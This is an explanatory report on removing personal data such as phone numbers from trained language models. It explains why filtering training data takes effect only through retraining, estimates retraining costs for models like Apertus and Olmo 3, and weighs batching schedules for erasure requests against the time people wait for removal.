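# Removing sensitive text from language models: when filtered data requires retraining, and what retraining costs

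## Why does filtering the training data not change a model that is already trained?

A large language model writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the web, including phone numbers, home addresses and medical details. The model can reproduce some of that text. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2021 the Korean chatbot Iruda generated the exact home addresses and bank account numbers of real people, and a lawsuit followed under Korean privacy law. European data protection law, the GDPR, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. So a developer may well have to remove a phone number from a model already in use. Deleting the number from the training collection, the obvious first step, does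 not change that model.

### How a phone number gets into a model

For example, a woman's mobile number might appear on four web pages: her choir's newsletter, a business directory, a second site that copied the directory page word for word, and an old forum thread where a friend posted the number with half the digits spelled as words. A developer's web scrape collects all four pages.

Training begins by cutting the pages into tokens, the units a model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of one. The model itself is a set of weights, numbers that start out random and that together determine how probable each possible next token is. Ishihara (2023), in *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models*, gives the quantity that training drives down, called the loss. For a sequence of $n$ tokens it comes to

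$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{q_k}$$

where $q_k$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights, gave to the $k$-th token on the strength of the tokens before it. Suppose each of the ten digits in the woman's number is one token. If the model gives every digit an even one-in-ten chance, its loss on the number is about 23 (ten times the natural logarithm of ten). If it gives each correct digit 99 per cent, the loss falls to about 0.1, and the model will write out the whole number correctly about nine times in ten. No general rule of English predicts one person's digits, so the loss on them falls only if the weights come to encode something specific to her. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, make the same point about rare training examples in general.

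Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, and uses trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller dataset to teach it a task or subject. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that fine-tunes someone else's pretrained model on its own patients' data. Either stage can leave private text in the weights.

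A model has memorised a training sequence if some prompt leads it to reproduce that sequence word for word or nearly so. Recovering the text this way is called extraction. The prompt can be as simple as "Bob's phone number is", one of Ishihara's examples. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites attacks that extracted near-verbatim training text even from large production models.

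In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured how often models reproduce phone numbers and other personal information from their training data. They checked by hand 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers in the Pile, a public pretraining corpus of 383 billion tokens, then gave models trained on the Pile up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each item. The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, completed 13.6 per cent of the items exactly. It completed phone numbers least often, with two of the 61 written without a country code (3.3 per cent) and four of the 81 written with one (4.9 per cent). The Pile holds an estimated 278,000 real phone numbers without a country code. At the same rate, the model could complete about nine thousand of them, though two completions are weak evidence for any rate.

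The more often the number occurs in the training data, the more likely the model is to reproduce it. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted the training sequences that appeared in text models generated freely. A sequence present ten times in the data appeared about a thousand times more often than one present once. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted made-up biographies and other texts into pretraining data, some once and some as many as 256 times, and found that the risk depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus. Four copies of a phone number in 100 billion tokens are a greater risk than four copies in 500 billion. A single copy is still a risk. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned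 models on text in which every email address occurred exactly once, and extracted some of the addresses.

### Three ways to clean the data

Preprocessing defences are privacy measures that developers apply to the data before training. The usual ones are scrubbing, deduplication and the deletion of listed records, and they do quite different things to the woman's four pages.

Scrubbing means searching for a category of text, such as anything shaped like a phone number, and masking or removing it. Developers mostly scrub pretraining corpora with regular expressions, which are fixed patterns of characters. Detectors that use a trained model are slightly more accurate but, as Subramani and colleagues note, far too slow for hundreds of billions of tokens. A pattern will catch the number in the newsletter and on both directory pages, but will probably miss the one in the forum post. It will also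 flag many strings that aren't phone numbers. The improved detectors that Subramani and colleagues wrote flagged 1.28 million strings in the Pile as plain phone numbers, and the researchers expect about 22 per cent of those to be real. One false alarm was 2147483647, the largest value of a common integer type in programming, which has ten digits and begins with the area code for Dallas. The researchers audited only flagged strings, so they give no figure for the real numbers that the detectors missed.

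In a test on one fine-tuning dataset, *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that scrubbing dealt well with email addresses but left nearly half of all mentions of places unmasked. It also masked some medication doses because they looked like dates of birth. Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) describe a more basic problem in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*. Scrubbing is practical where sensitive information has a consistent format whatever the context, but most private facts in ordinary prose have no such format. A sentence about a neighbour's divorce, for example, has no pattern to match. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) therefore treats removing identifiers and rewriting distinctive context as separate defences.

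Deduplication removes repeated text, whoever it concerns. Most web corpora already go through it at the level of whole documents, which removes one of the two identical directory pages. A finer version looks for passages repeated across different documents. In the corpus that Kandpal and colleagues tested, it removed only exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, which is much longer than a phone number. The newsletter and the directory share little besides the woman's ten digits, so both keep them. After both kinds of deduplication, her number is still on three of the four pages. Because repetition sharply increases extraction, deduplication is worth doing to make extraction rarer across the corpus as a whole. But a developer cannot use it to target her number. Smith and colleagues say that deduplication lowers memorisation on average but cannot guarantee anything about a specific example.

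Only the deletion of listed records starts from a particular person's request. Somebody supplies a list of pages or strings, and the developer removes the matching text from the corpus. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues suggest Google's form for removing search results, which asks for exact web addresses, as a possible model for such requests. This kind of deletion works at scale. Before inserting their test passages into a 500-billion-token corpus, Wei and colleagues deleted every document that already matched one of them, 7,540 documents or less than 0.002 per cent of the total. When short passages produced too many chance matches, they dropped those passages from the experiment instead. A developer can't drop a real request in the same way, and a phone number is also a short string. The list and the search must also be complete, because a copy stays in the corpus if the woman has forgotten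 the forum thread or the search covers only the usual ways of writing a number.

### What deletion leaves in place

Each of these defences changes the training text, which is stored separately from the model's weights. When the program responds to a prompt, it computes with the prompt and the weights and never opens the training text. This is why a person can download the weights to a laptop, disconnect it from the internet and still extract training text from the model.

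The link between the two files runs one way and lies in the past. In its simplest form, training takes a batch of text, works out the direction in which a small change to the weights would most reduce the loss, and moves the weights a little that way. After $T$ such steps the weights are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \mathcal{L}_t(\theta_{t-1})$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $\eta$ the size of a step and $\nabla \mathcal{L}_t$ the direction computed from batch $t$. The newsletter page contributed to one term of that sum, perhaps at step 40,000. Deleting the page today alters no term. Nor can the developer simply subtract the term for step 40,000, even with a record of it, because the program computed every later term at weights that the page had already shifted. The page's influence runs through all the steps that followed.

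Blanco-Justicia and colleagues state this more abstractly, writing $A(D)$ for the model that a learning procedure $A$ returns from a dataset $D$. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the batches), so two runs on the same data give different models, and the definition of forgetting has to compare distributions of models. A method forgets a set of records $D_f$ exactly if it yields the same distribution as training on $D$ without $D_f$. Retraining from the start on the reduced dataset meets this definition trivially, but removing $D_f$ from $D$ and continuing to use the old $A(D)$ does not.

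### The claim, and two ways to read it

This report examines a claim that Jang and colleagues made in 2022. They wrote that data preprocessing requires retraining the model "every time individuals want to practice their RTBF", the right to be forgotten, and that the compute this takes makes preprocessing inadequate for large models. They said the same of differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence. They were arguing for an alternative, gradient-ascent unlearning, which adjusts the trained weights directly. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (Saha and Sinha, 2025) repeats the point, saying that preprocessing needs another training run each time it has to prevent the model from producing a new sequence, and so does not suit updates that concern only a few sequences. That paper is a review, and it cites Jang and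 colleagues for the claim that unlearning takes little compute, so the two papers are better treated as one argument stated twice than as two independent findings.

A data filter affects a model only through training. This follows from what a filter is, so no experiment could overturn it. If a company removes a woman's number from its training data but keeps serving the old model, the removal does not change that model. The company can still truthfully tell her that the number is no longer in its training data. Xiong and colleagues classify defences accordingly, with data cleaning among the training-time measures and unlearning among those applied afterwards.

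The other claim, a practical one, is that each removal needs its own full training run. This does not follow from the logical claim, and it looks too strong as a general rule. If a thousand people ask for deletion between one run and the next, the developer can delete all their records and train once. Retraining also need not start from scratch, because the developer can resume from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the text in question. And the developer may have been about to train a new model anyway. The remaining worry about timing and cost is serious, but its size depends on the numbers involved.

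Filtering the training data requires retraining to take effect, but stopping the model from outputting the number may not. A developer can block the number with an output filter or change the weights in some other way. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* notes that output defences require no retraining, but restrict only what passes through the interface and leave the memorisation in place.

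### Four cases

How much the claim bites depends on when the filtering happens and on which data.

If the developer filters before the first training run, there is no earlier model to retrain. The developer pays only for running the filter, but loses any useful text it removes. The Allen Institute for AI filtered Dolma, the corpus behind its open model OLMo, this way, using an earlier set of pattern detectors. Subramani and colleagues found that almost nothing those detectors flagged as a phone number in the Pile was one. Filtering first also requires the developer to know in advance what will turn out to be sensitive, and the woman's request may arrive a year later.

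Jang and colleagues had in mind the case where the data is filtered after the model has been trained. Filtering then changes the corpus but leaves the deployed model as it was. It affects the model only if all or part of the training is run again on the filtered data.

The number is easier to remove if it entered only through fine-tuning data. The developer can delete the record from that small dataset and repeat the fine-tuning from the saved pretrained model. This is still retraining, but it costs a small fraction of what training from scratch would. Training the existing model further on clean text is a poor substitute. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned on Enron emails and then trained on a general set of instructions. Most of the personal data from the emails could still be extracted afterward. That model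 was an unusual type that fills in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right, but Xiong and colleagues report similar persistence in code-writing models after a later round of reinforcement learning.

Filtering the fine-tuning data does not remove a number that the model learned in pretraining, and the rest of the fine-tuning data may affect whether that number can be extracted. Borkar and colleagues could not extract some email addresses right after the model had seen them, but could do so after it had trained on other people's similar addresses. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues observe that a company that fine-tunes another firm's model has no access to the pretraining data, though the law may still require it to honor an erasure request. Such a company can neither filter that data nor rerun the pretraining.

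The last case is filtering for the next planned model. Developers replace their models regularly, and if a new pretraining run is already planned, leaving out four web pages adds almost nothing to its cost. The woman's number then disappears with the old model, provided the developer retires it. She has to wait until that happens, although the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay". If the developer published the old weights, copies will remain on other people's machines. The developer also has to keep the deletion list for later runs, because the next web scrape may find the choir's newsletter still online.

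## How much does it cost to retrain a language model?

If the developer has no new model planned, honouring the woman's request by retraining means paying for a run that would not otherwise have happened. Pretraining makes up most of the bill. A short formula predicts its size from two numbers that developers of open models usually publish:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of tokens in the training run, and $C$ is the computation in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and developers still use it to budget runs.

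### Where the 6 comes from

Most of a language model consists of layers that multiply a list of input numbers by a table of weights. For each token, every weight multiplies one input, and the program adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, or $2N$ per token for a model with $N$ weights. Computing a prediction requires only this step, called the forward pass.

Training also has to work out how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much again. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a report on models for Earth observation, gives the count for a single layer $y = xW^{\top}$ with $n$ weights. Once the program knows how the loss changes with the layer's outputs, it computes two more products:

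$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\,W \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\right)^{\top} x$$

The left-hand product is the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's inputs. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the calculation can continue backwards from there. The right-hand product gives the direction in which to move this layer's weights. Each product takes $2n$ operations per token, as does the forward pass, so the total is $6n$.

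The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation. Updating the weights takes a few operations per weight, but only once per batch, and a batch in a large run holds millions of tokens. Attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones, adds computation that grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025) puts it at $6SdL$ operations per token, for texts of $S$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers of width $d$. This addition is minor unless the texts are very long compared with the width of the model.

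Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and for these $N$ should count only the active weights. A table in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* lists Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active. It trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. That is less than half the computation of the next example, a model with one-fourteenth as many weights.

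### Seventy billion weights and fifteen trillion tokens

Apertus 70B is an open model that a group of Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in 2025. It has 70 billion weights, all of them active, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

The price of this compute depends on the chips' speed and hourly cost. Apertus was trained on Nvidia's GH200. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports sustained speeds of 382 and 415 trillion FLOPs a second for two small models on the same chip, around 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. At 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) FLOPs a second per chip, training Apertus would take about 4.4 million chip-hours, or 45 days on 4,096 chips. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $11 million.

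Leaving out the woman's four pages hardly changes this. If they come to 4,000 tokens, the developer saves about four seconds on one chip.

The formula gets the computation about right. In the model's technical report, *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) counted the operations in more detail and got 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, 7 per cent more than the formula gives. Attention accounts for nearly all of the difference.

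The estimate is less accurate for chip-hours, because it assumed that each chip would perform 400 trillion FLOPs a second, which was too optimistic. The main run took around 6 million chip-hours, over a third more than estimated. With all 4,096 chips running, each processed 723 tokens a second, or about 300 trillion FLOPs a second. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used at most 160 chips, and efficiency falls as more chips exchange results. Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured 80 per cent parallel efficiency at full scale. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 6 million chip-hours cost $15 million.

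Even that figure excludes failures, downtime and the slow early period. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run with the software already working would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads. That is 8.8 million chip-hours, or $22 million, twice what the simple calculation gives. It is probably the closest of these figures to the price of full retraining.

The hourly price is uncertain too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOPs to dollars in a similar way. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and that pretraining on a related Nvidia chip runs at 15 to 35 per cent of theoretical speed. For 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, those ranges give a cost of about $8 million to $35 million. Estimates of this kind give little more than the order of magnitude.

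### What developers have reported

Research-scale models are cheap to retrain. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports using 790 chip-hours to train a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, which comes to about $2,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports training a somewhat more ambitious model for no more than $5,090 by using RTX 5090 cards, which Nvidia sells mainly for gaming.

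Small models meant for actual use cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to train. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, trained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, on 384 chips. The company's announcement, *SmolLM3*, reports 24 days of training on 11.2 trillion tokens, and its later playbook budgets 30 days, including downtime. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a cost of €500,000 for a whole training pipeline, at €2 per chip-hour.

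The best documented case for a medium-sized model is the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that it took 56 days, on a cluster of 1,024 chips, to go from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. They put the cost at $2.75 million, based on $2 per chip-hour.

The leading companies publish much less, so figures for frontier training costs are mostly outside estimates. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts figures from the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026. The most expensive training run in the chart cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that GPT-4 cost $40 million, including energy and the wear on the hardware. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about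 twice as high on average, so the frontier figures are not strictly comparable with the rental-based ones for smaller models.

| Model | Training computation (FLOPs) | Chip-hours | Elapsed days | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: SmolLM3, 3 billion weights (2025) | 2.0 × 10²³ † | 276,480 | 30 | $690,000 † | Hugging Face |
| Small: EngGPT2 (2026) | 5.7 × 10²² | 250,000 | – | €500,000 | *EngGPT2* |
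| Medium: Olmo 3, 32 billion weights (2025) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ † | 1.4 million † | 56 | $2.75 million | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Medium: Apertus, 70 billion weights (2025) | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 million, or 8.8 million † with overheads | 90 (estimate for a repeat) | $15 million to $22 million † | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
| Frontier: most expensive run to July 2026 | – | – | – | hundreds of millions of dollars | Poleg |
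| History: DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ † | – | – | $5.6 million | Ettinger and colleagues |
| History: GPT-4 (2023) | – | – | – | $40 million | *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* |

† Calculated from published figures, at $2.50 per chip-hour where a price was needed.

Training the two small models took similar numbers of chip-hours, although SmolLM3 required about three and a half times as much computation. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on newer chips, and the EngGPT2 team's older chips ran at only 21 per cent of their theoretical speed during pretraining. The same retraining job can therefore cost one developer several times what it costs another.

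### Costs outside the formula

The formula covers one uninterrupted pretraining run. Before that run starts, the developer has to find and remove the sensitive text. Searching a corpus for a listed phone number or web address needs only ordinary processors. A filter that uses a trained model needs more compute, but it runs only the forward pass, which takes two FLOPs per weight per token.

A detector with 300 million weights would need 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs to read all 15 trillion tokens of the Apertus training run, about a seven-hundredth of the training computation. At the speed and price assumed above, that would cost about $16,000. The real figure would be higher, because small models use large chips inefficiently and the raw collection is bigger than the training set. Hernández-Cano and colleagues started with 47 trillion tokens of multilingual web text alone. Such a detector is far slower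 than simple pattern matching, but even an inefficient filter is cheap compared with the retraining that has to follow. Staff time may well cost more than the chips, because somebody has to decide whether a half-spelled number in a forum thread is the woman's.

Failures can also add to the computing time that training takes. The main pretraining stage of Olmo 3 took about 980,000 chip-hours, a quarter more than the roughly 780,000 it would have needed at full speed. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the lost time to crashes and other engineering problems. The Apertus team tried a faster number format on its smaller, 8-billion-weight model, but the loss jumped after 300 billion tokens and the team went back to the earlier state. Hugging Face used 46,080 chip-hours, a sixth as many as the main run, for a restart and debugging after an unexpected problem with SmolLM3. A developer repeating a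 known recipe should have fewer unexpected problems, but hardware failures can still occur.

Retraining on filtered data repeats the final training run but reuses the results of earlier experiments, so most of the other money spent on developing the model does not have to be spent again. Hugging Face ran more than 100 trial runs for SmolLM3 to compare designs and data, which took 115,200 chip-hours. The final run is a smaller share of the total at frontier companies. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs of the models it released. At two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23 and 12 per cent. Treating a company's whole research budget as the cost of retraining would therefore overstate it several times over.

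Developers also have to repeat the stages after pretraining. They usually fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers, then train it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and receives rewards for good ones. Each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Retraining from scratch changes the weights throughout the model, so the developer can't simply take the changes these stages made to the old model and add them to the new one.

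For Olmo 3, these stages took about nine of the 56 days. On a cluster of 1,024 chips, that is about 221,000 chip-hours, or about $440,000 at $2 per chip-hour, though not every chip was busy all the time. Part of the time was spent trying several settings for each stage. A developer who already knows the best settings could skip some of that, provided they still suit the new weights. After the first release, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which adds roughly $226,000. A dollar also buys less computation in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Denain and Wu assume lower chip efficiency for reinforcement learning because generating text keeps the chips less busy.

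Then the developer has to test the new model, because the old model's test results don't apply to it. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 12 hours on evaluation, merging and checks after the fine-tuning stage alone. They note that testing uses a larger share of computation after pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers. Before releasing Apertus, its developers also tested by hand for dangerous answers, including medical disinformation and claims about private individuals. Customers who already rely on the old model may have to run their own tests before switching.

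### Rerunning only the fine-tuning

If the number entered through the fine-tuning data, the developer can keep the pretrained model and skip almost all of this. The fine-tuning set for Apertus holds about 4.2 million examples. Each has at most 4,096 tokens, so one pass through the set covers at most 17 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (17 \times 10^{9}) \approx 7.1 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

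At the same speed and price as before, that takes about 5,000 chip-hours and costs just over $12,000. The same calculation gave $11 million for pretraining, almost 900 times as much. Most examples are shorter than the limit, so the true cost of one pass is probably lower.

The records from Olmo 3 suggest the estimate is reasonable. Ettinger and colleagues ran fine-tuning four times in parallel, each with a different step size, on 256 chips for 36 hours. Each run took about 9,200 chip-hours and cost about $18,000 at their price of $2 per chip-hour, so all four cost about $74,000. The whole model cost $2.75 million. In the EngGPT2 project, everything after pretraining and its extensions took 4,000 of the 250,000 chip-hours.

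The saving is smaller when other stages follow the one being repeated. If the developer of Olmo 3 deleted a record from the fine-tuning data, it would also have to repeat the preference training and reinforcement learning, which were built on the old fine-tuned weights. The cost could then approach the $440,000 for all nine days, about a sixth of the cost of the full model. A record that appears only in the last stage is cheaper to remove because the developer would repeat only that stage.

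Many fine-tuning jobs are far smaller. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 50,000 patient notes of 1,000 tokens each. Deleting one patient's notes and repeating the job takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or an hour and a half on a single chip, and costs less than $4. Even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the training would cost less than the staff time needed to check the new model.

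## Why are frequent small removals the worst case for retraining?

A full training run costs almost the same whether the developer first removes one phone number or a million web pages. Jang and colleagues tested their unlearning method on sequences of 200 tokens. Deleting one of these sequences from the 15 trillion tokens of the Apertus run would reduce its $11 million cost by roughly a seventieth of a cent.

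The developer pays for the data that stays in. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, timed training on increasing shares of two small datasets and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of examples. Suppose a dataset has $N$ examples and $K$ people each ask for one to be removed. A developer who retrains after every request processes

$$(N-1) + (N-2) + \dots + (N-K) = KN - \frac{K(K+1)}{2}$$

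examples. One who waits for all $K$ requests and retrains once processes only $N-K$. When $K$ is tiny compared with $N$, the first developer does about $K$ times as much work for the same final model.

In practice $K$ is tiny. Bourtoule and colleagues estimate around one removal request per million examples, based on research into Google's experience with the right to be forgotten.

### The cost of a request and the wait

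If a run costs $R$ and deals with $n$ requests, each request costs $R/n$. The wait has two parts. When requests arrive evenly and runs start at intervals of $T$, the average person waits $T/2$ for a run to begin, then the length of the run, $L$:

$$\text{cost per request} = \frac{R}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{average wait} = \frac{T}{2} + L$$

The $11 million run lasts about 45 days on 4,096 chips. If each million pages led to one removal request a year, a corpus of 1.2 billion pages would produce about 1,200 requests a year.

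| Schedule | Requests per run | Cost per year | Cost per request | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run per request | 1 | $13.2 billion | $11 million | 1.5 months |
| Monthly runs | 100 | $132 million | $110,000 | 2 months |
| Quarterly runs | 300 | $44 million | about $37,000 | 3 months |
| One yearly run | 1,200 | $11 million | about $9,200 | 7.5 months |

The schedule in the top row, which Jang and colleagues had in mind, is hardly feasible at any price. A new request would arrive about every seven hours, so about 148 runs would be under way at once, on 600,000 chips. A developer with a single 4,096-chip cluster would need 148 years to work through one year's requests. The average person's wait would be two weeks shorter than with monthly runs.

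Batching therefore makes the literal claim false, but faster removal is still expensive. A year of runs costs $R/T$ and the average wait before a run starts is $T/2$, so their product is always $R/2$. Halving that wait therefore doubles the yearly cost. Running more often doesn't shorten $L$, but using more chips for each run would, at some loss of efficiency.

The average cost also doesn't show how much depends on whether a removal can wait for a scheduled run. Adding a request to a scheduled run costs only the search for the person's records, while starting a run early because one person can't wait costs the full $11 million. A yearly run costs the same for 12 requests as for 12,000, but with 12 it comes to over $900,000 each. To this extent, Saha and Sinha are right that preprocessing does not suit updates to a few sequences. Retraining costs the most per removal when only a few people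 ask and they need an answer soon, and the most in total when many people ask and each needs an answer soon.

*Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) proposes that a company such as OpenAI could collect removal requests and satisfy them together in a yearly retraining, which is roughly the bottom row of the table. Policymakers would set deadlines that companies can afford to meet.

The table probably understates the waits. Epoch AI lists training times of 72 days for Llama 2-70B, which has as many weights as Apertus, 89 days for the much larger Llama 3.1-405B, and 133 days for EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-weight model from LG. It also estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown by about 40 per cent a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because better chips and methods arrive during the run. With a nine-month run, the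 yearly schedule would mean an average wait of 15 months.

The formula also assumes that a cluster is free when the interval ends, but it may not be. In *Apertus 1.5*, which describes the successor to Apertus, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report that an unrelated job needed their whole supercomputer for about two weeks in the middle of the project. During that time they could train only on nights and weekends.

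### What happens while people wait

Until the new model replaces the old one, the old one can still produce the text, and anybody who tries the right prompt may extract it unless the developer blocks it in some other way. The number of people waiting for a removal at any moment is the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by the average wait. With yearly runs, that is 1,200 × 7.5/12, or 750 people. Monthly runs reduce it to 200.

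About 148 more requests will arrive during a 45-day training run. The developer could in principle still remove a person's page if training has not yet reached it. If requests and pages are spread evenly over the run, about half of these requests will come too late, because the page will already have affected the new weights.

Even the lucky half may have to wait, because changing the data during a run can disrupt it. Xu and colleagues fixed the list of datasets before each stage of training began. Their program computes the document order from the whole list, so changing the list partway through would have made it skip some documents and repeat others without warning. Overwriting a page with filler of the same length might avoid the problem, but somebody has to build and test that procedure first. Without it, all 148 people wait for the next run. On a yearly schedule, a person who asks the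 day after a run starts will wait more than 13 months.

So the new model is already behind on removals when it is released. Its release may also prompt new requests. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, describe a hypothetical user, Alice, who tries a model soon after its release and sees no reason to ask for deletion. Several updates later, after other people's data has been removed, the model starts to reproduce hers. She then makes a request that no earlier batch could have included. They also cite an experiment in which removing the examples most exposed to one kind of privacy attack left other examples newly exposed. That attack tests whether a record was in the training data, which is easier than extracting the record.

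Frequent retraining might also carry a privacy risk, apart from its cost. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, perfect retraining after each deletion lets an attacker who controls a few participants reconstruct nearly everyone's data. The result is theoretical and does not establish that the attack would work on a large language model. But it means that retraining after every request is not necessarily safest for the people whose data remains.

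### Copies that are already out

When only the developer runs a model, the wait for a removal to take effect ends once the developer switches off the old weights. The wait may never end if people can download the model, because a corrected release doesn't delete the old file from their machines.

A single release can put many such files into circulation. Xu and colleagues published nine sets of weights for Apertus 1.5, covering two model sizes at several stages of training, along with further intermediate checkpoints. Users have to accept a usage policy before downloading the two final models, and the same system lets the team send them updates, so it can tell them when a cleaner version exists. Many developers of open models can't do this. However, the team can't make users install the new version, and the Apache 2.0 licence allows them to keep the old weights and pass them on.

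Retraining also affects organisations that build on the weights. If a bank has fine-tuned the old model on its own documents, its model still derives partly from the woman's four pages. To benefit from the retraining, the bank must fine-tune the new weights and test the result. Suppose 500 organisations had each spent $12,000 fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight Apertus. Repeating this for a new version would cost them $6 million in computing, over half the cost of the pretraining run, and the developer's $R$ would not include it. With monthly runs, they would pay this 12 times a year. Many would presumably skip most versions, and their customers would go on using the old weights.

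Handling requests before publication helps only the people who know by then that they need to ask. In Cianfarani and Cohen's second example, a company lets the public try a model, collects deletion requests, processes them together and then publishes the weights. Bob tests the trial version, finds nothing about himself and makes no request, but the published version reproduces his information. Alice could still ask the company to update the model it was running, but Bob can do nothing about copies that other people have downloaded. For open models, the date of publication matters more than the interval between retraining runs.

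### When retraining is affordable

The objection depends on a large $R$, but $R$ can be trivial for small models. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) reports an experiment on a small image classifier with eight deletion requests in a row, each for 1,000 images. Retraining after every request took 9,854 seconds in total, or about 20 minutes each time. Of the two unlearning methods tested, one took 461 seconds and the other took longer than retraining, because it first had to train extra models to estimate its target. A developer with a model this small has little reason to accept the uncertainty of an approximate method.

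The same is true of small fine-tuning jobs. The hospital from the earlier example, with 1,200 requests a year, could repeat its fine-tuning after every request on a single chip for under $5,000 in total. Liu considers fine-tuning data much easier to deal with than pretraining data.

Even at $12,000 a time, repeating the Apertus fine-tuning for each of 1,200 requests would cost $14.4 million, more than the price of one complete pretraining run. Handling the requests in monthly batches would cut the total to $144,000, or $120 a request, and each repeat would take days at most.

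Retraining is also better suited to one large removal than to many small ones. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a guild of romance novelists voting to withdraw all their books from a model's training data at once. If the request covered 100,000 books, an $11 million retraining run would cost $110 per book. But the developer would have to find every quotation and copy, and the retrained model might write worse fiction.

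Finally, removals add almost nothing to the developer's costs if it already plans to replace the model. This is the strongest reply to the objection, but it works only if the replacement is trained from random weights. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a discussion among academic experts and data protection regulators in which one expert doubted that this would remain the usual practice. As a family of models matures, new releases may become rarer, and developers may update an existing base model instead of training a new one from scratch. Participants also thought companies might hesitate to remove large amounts of data in case the model got worse.

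Apertus 1.5 is an example of such an update. Xu and colleagues started from the finished weights of the first version and trained the 70-billion-weight model on another 2 trillion tokens. This took about 1.5 million chip-hours, a quarter of what the original run needed. The team cleaned the new data carefully, for instance by excluding even older copies of pages from websites whose owners have since opted out of crawling. But the starting weights still came from training on the earlier collection. The training method for both versions skips a random subset of tokens to discourage word-for-word memorisation, so a phone number is less likely to remain in Apertus than in most models.

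If the woman's four pages had been in the original Apertus data and she had asked for their removal after that run, version 1.5 could not have left them out completely, because it was not trained from scratch. Xu and colleagues halved the planned training of the larger model to free resources for their next pretraining project. If that project starts from random weights, it would be the first chance to exclude her pages completely.

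## Can a removal repeat only part of the training?

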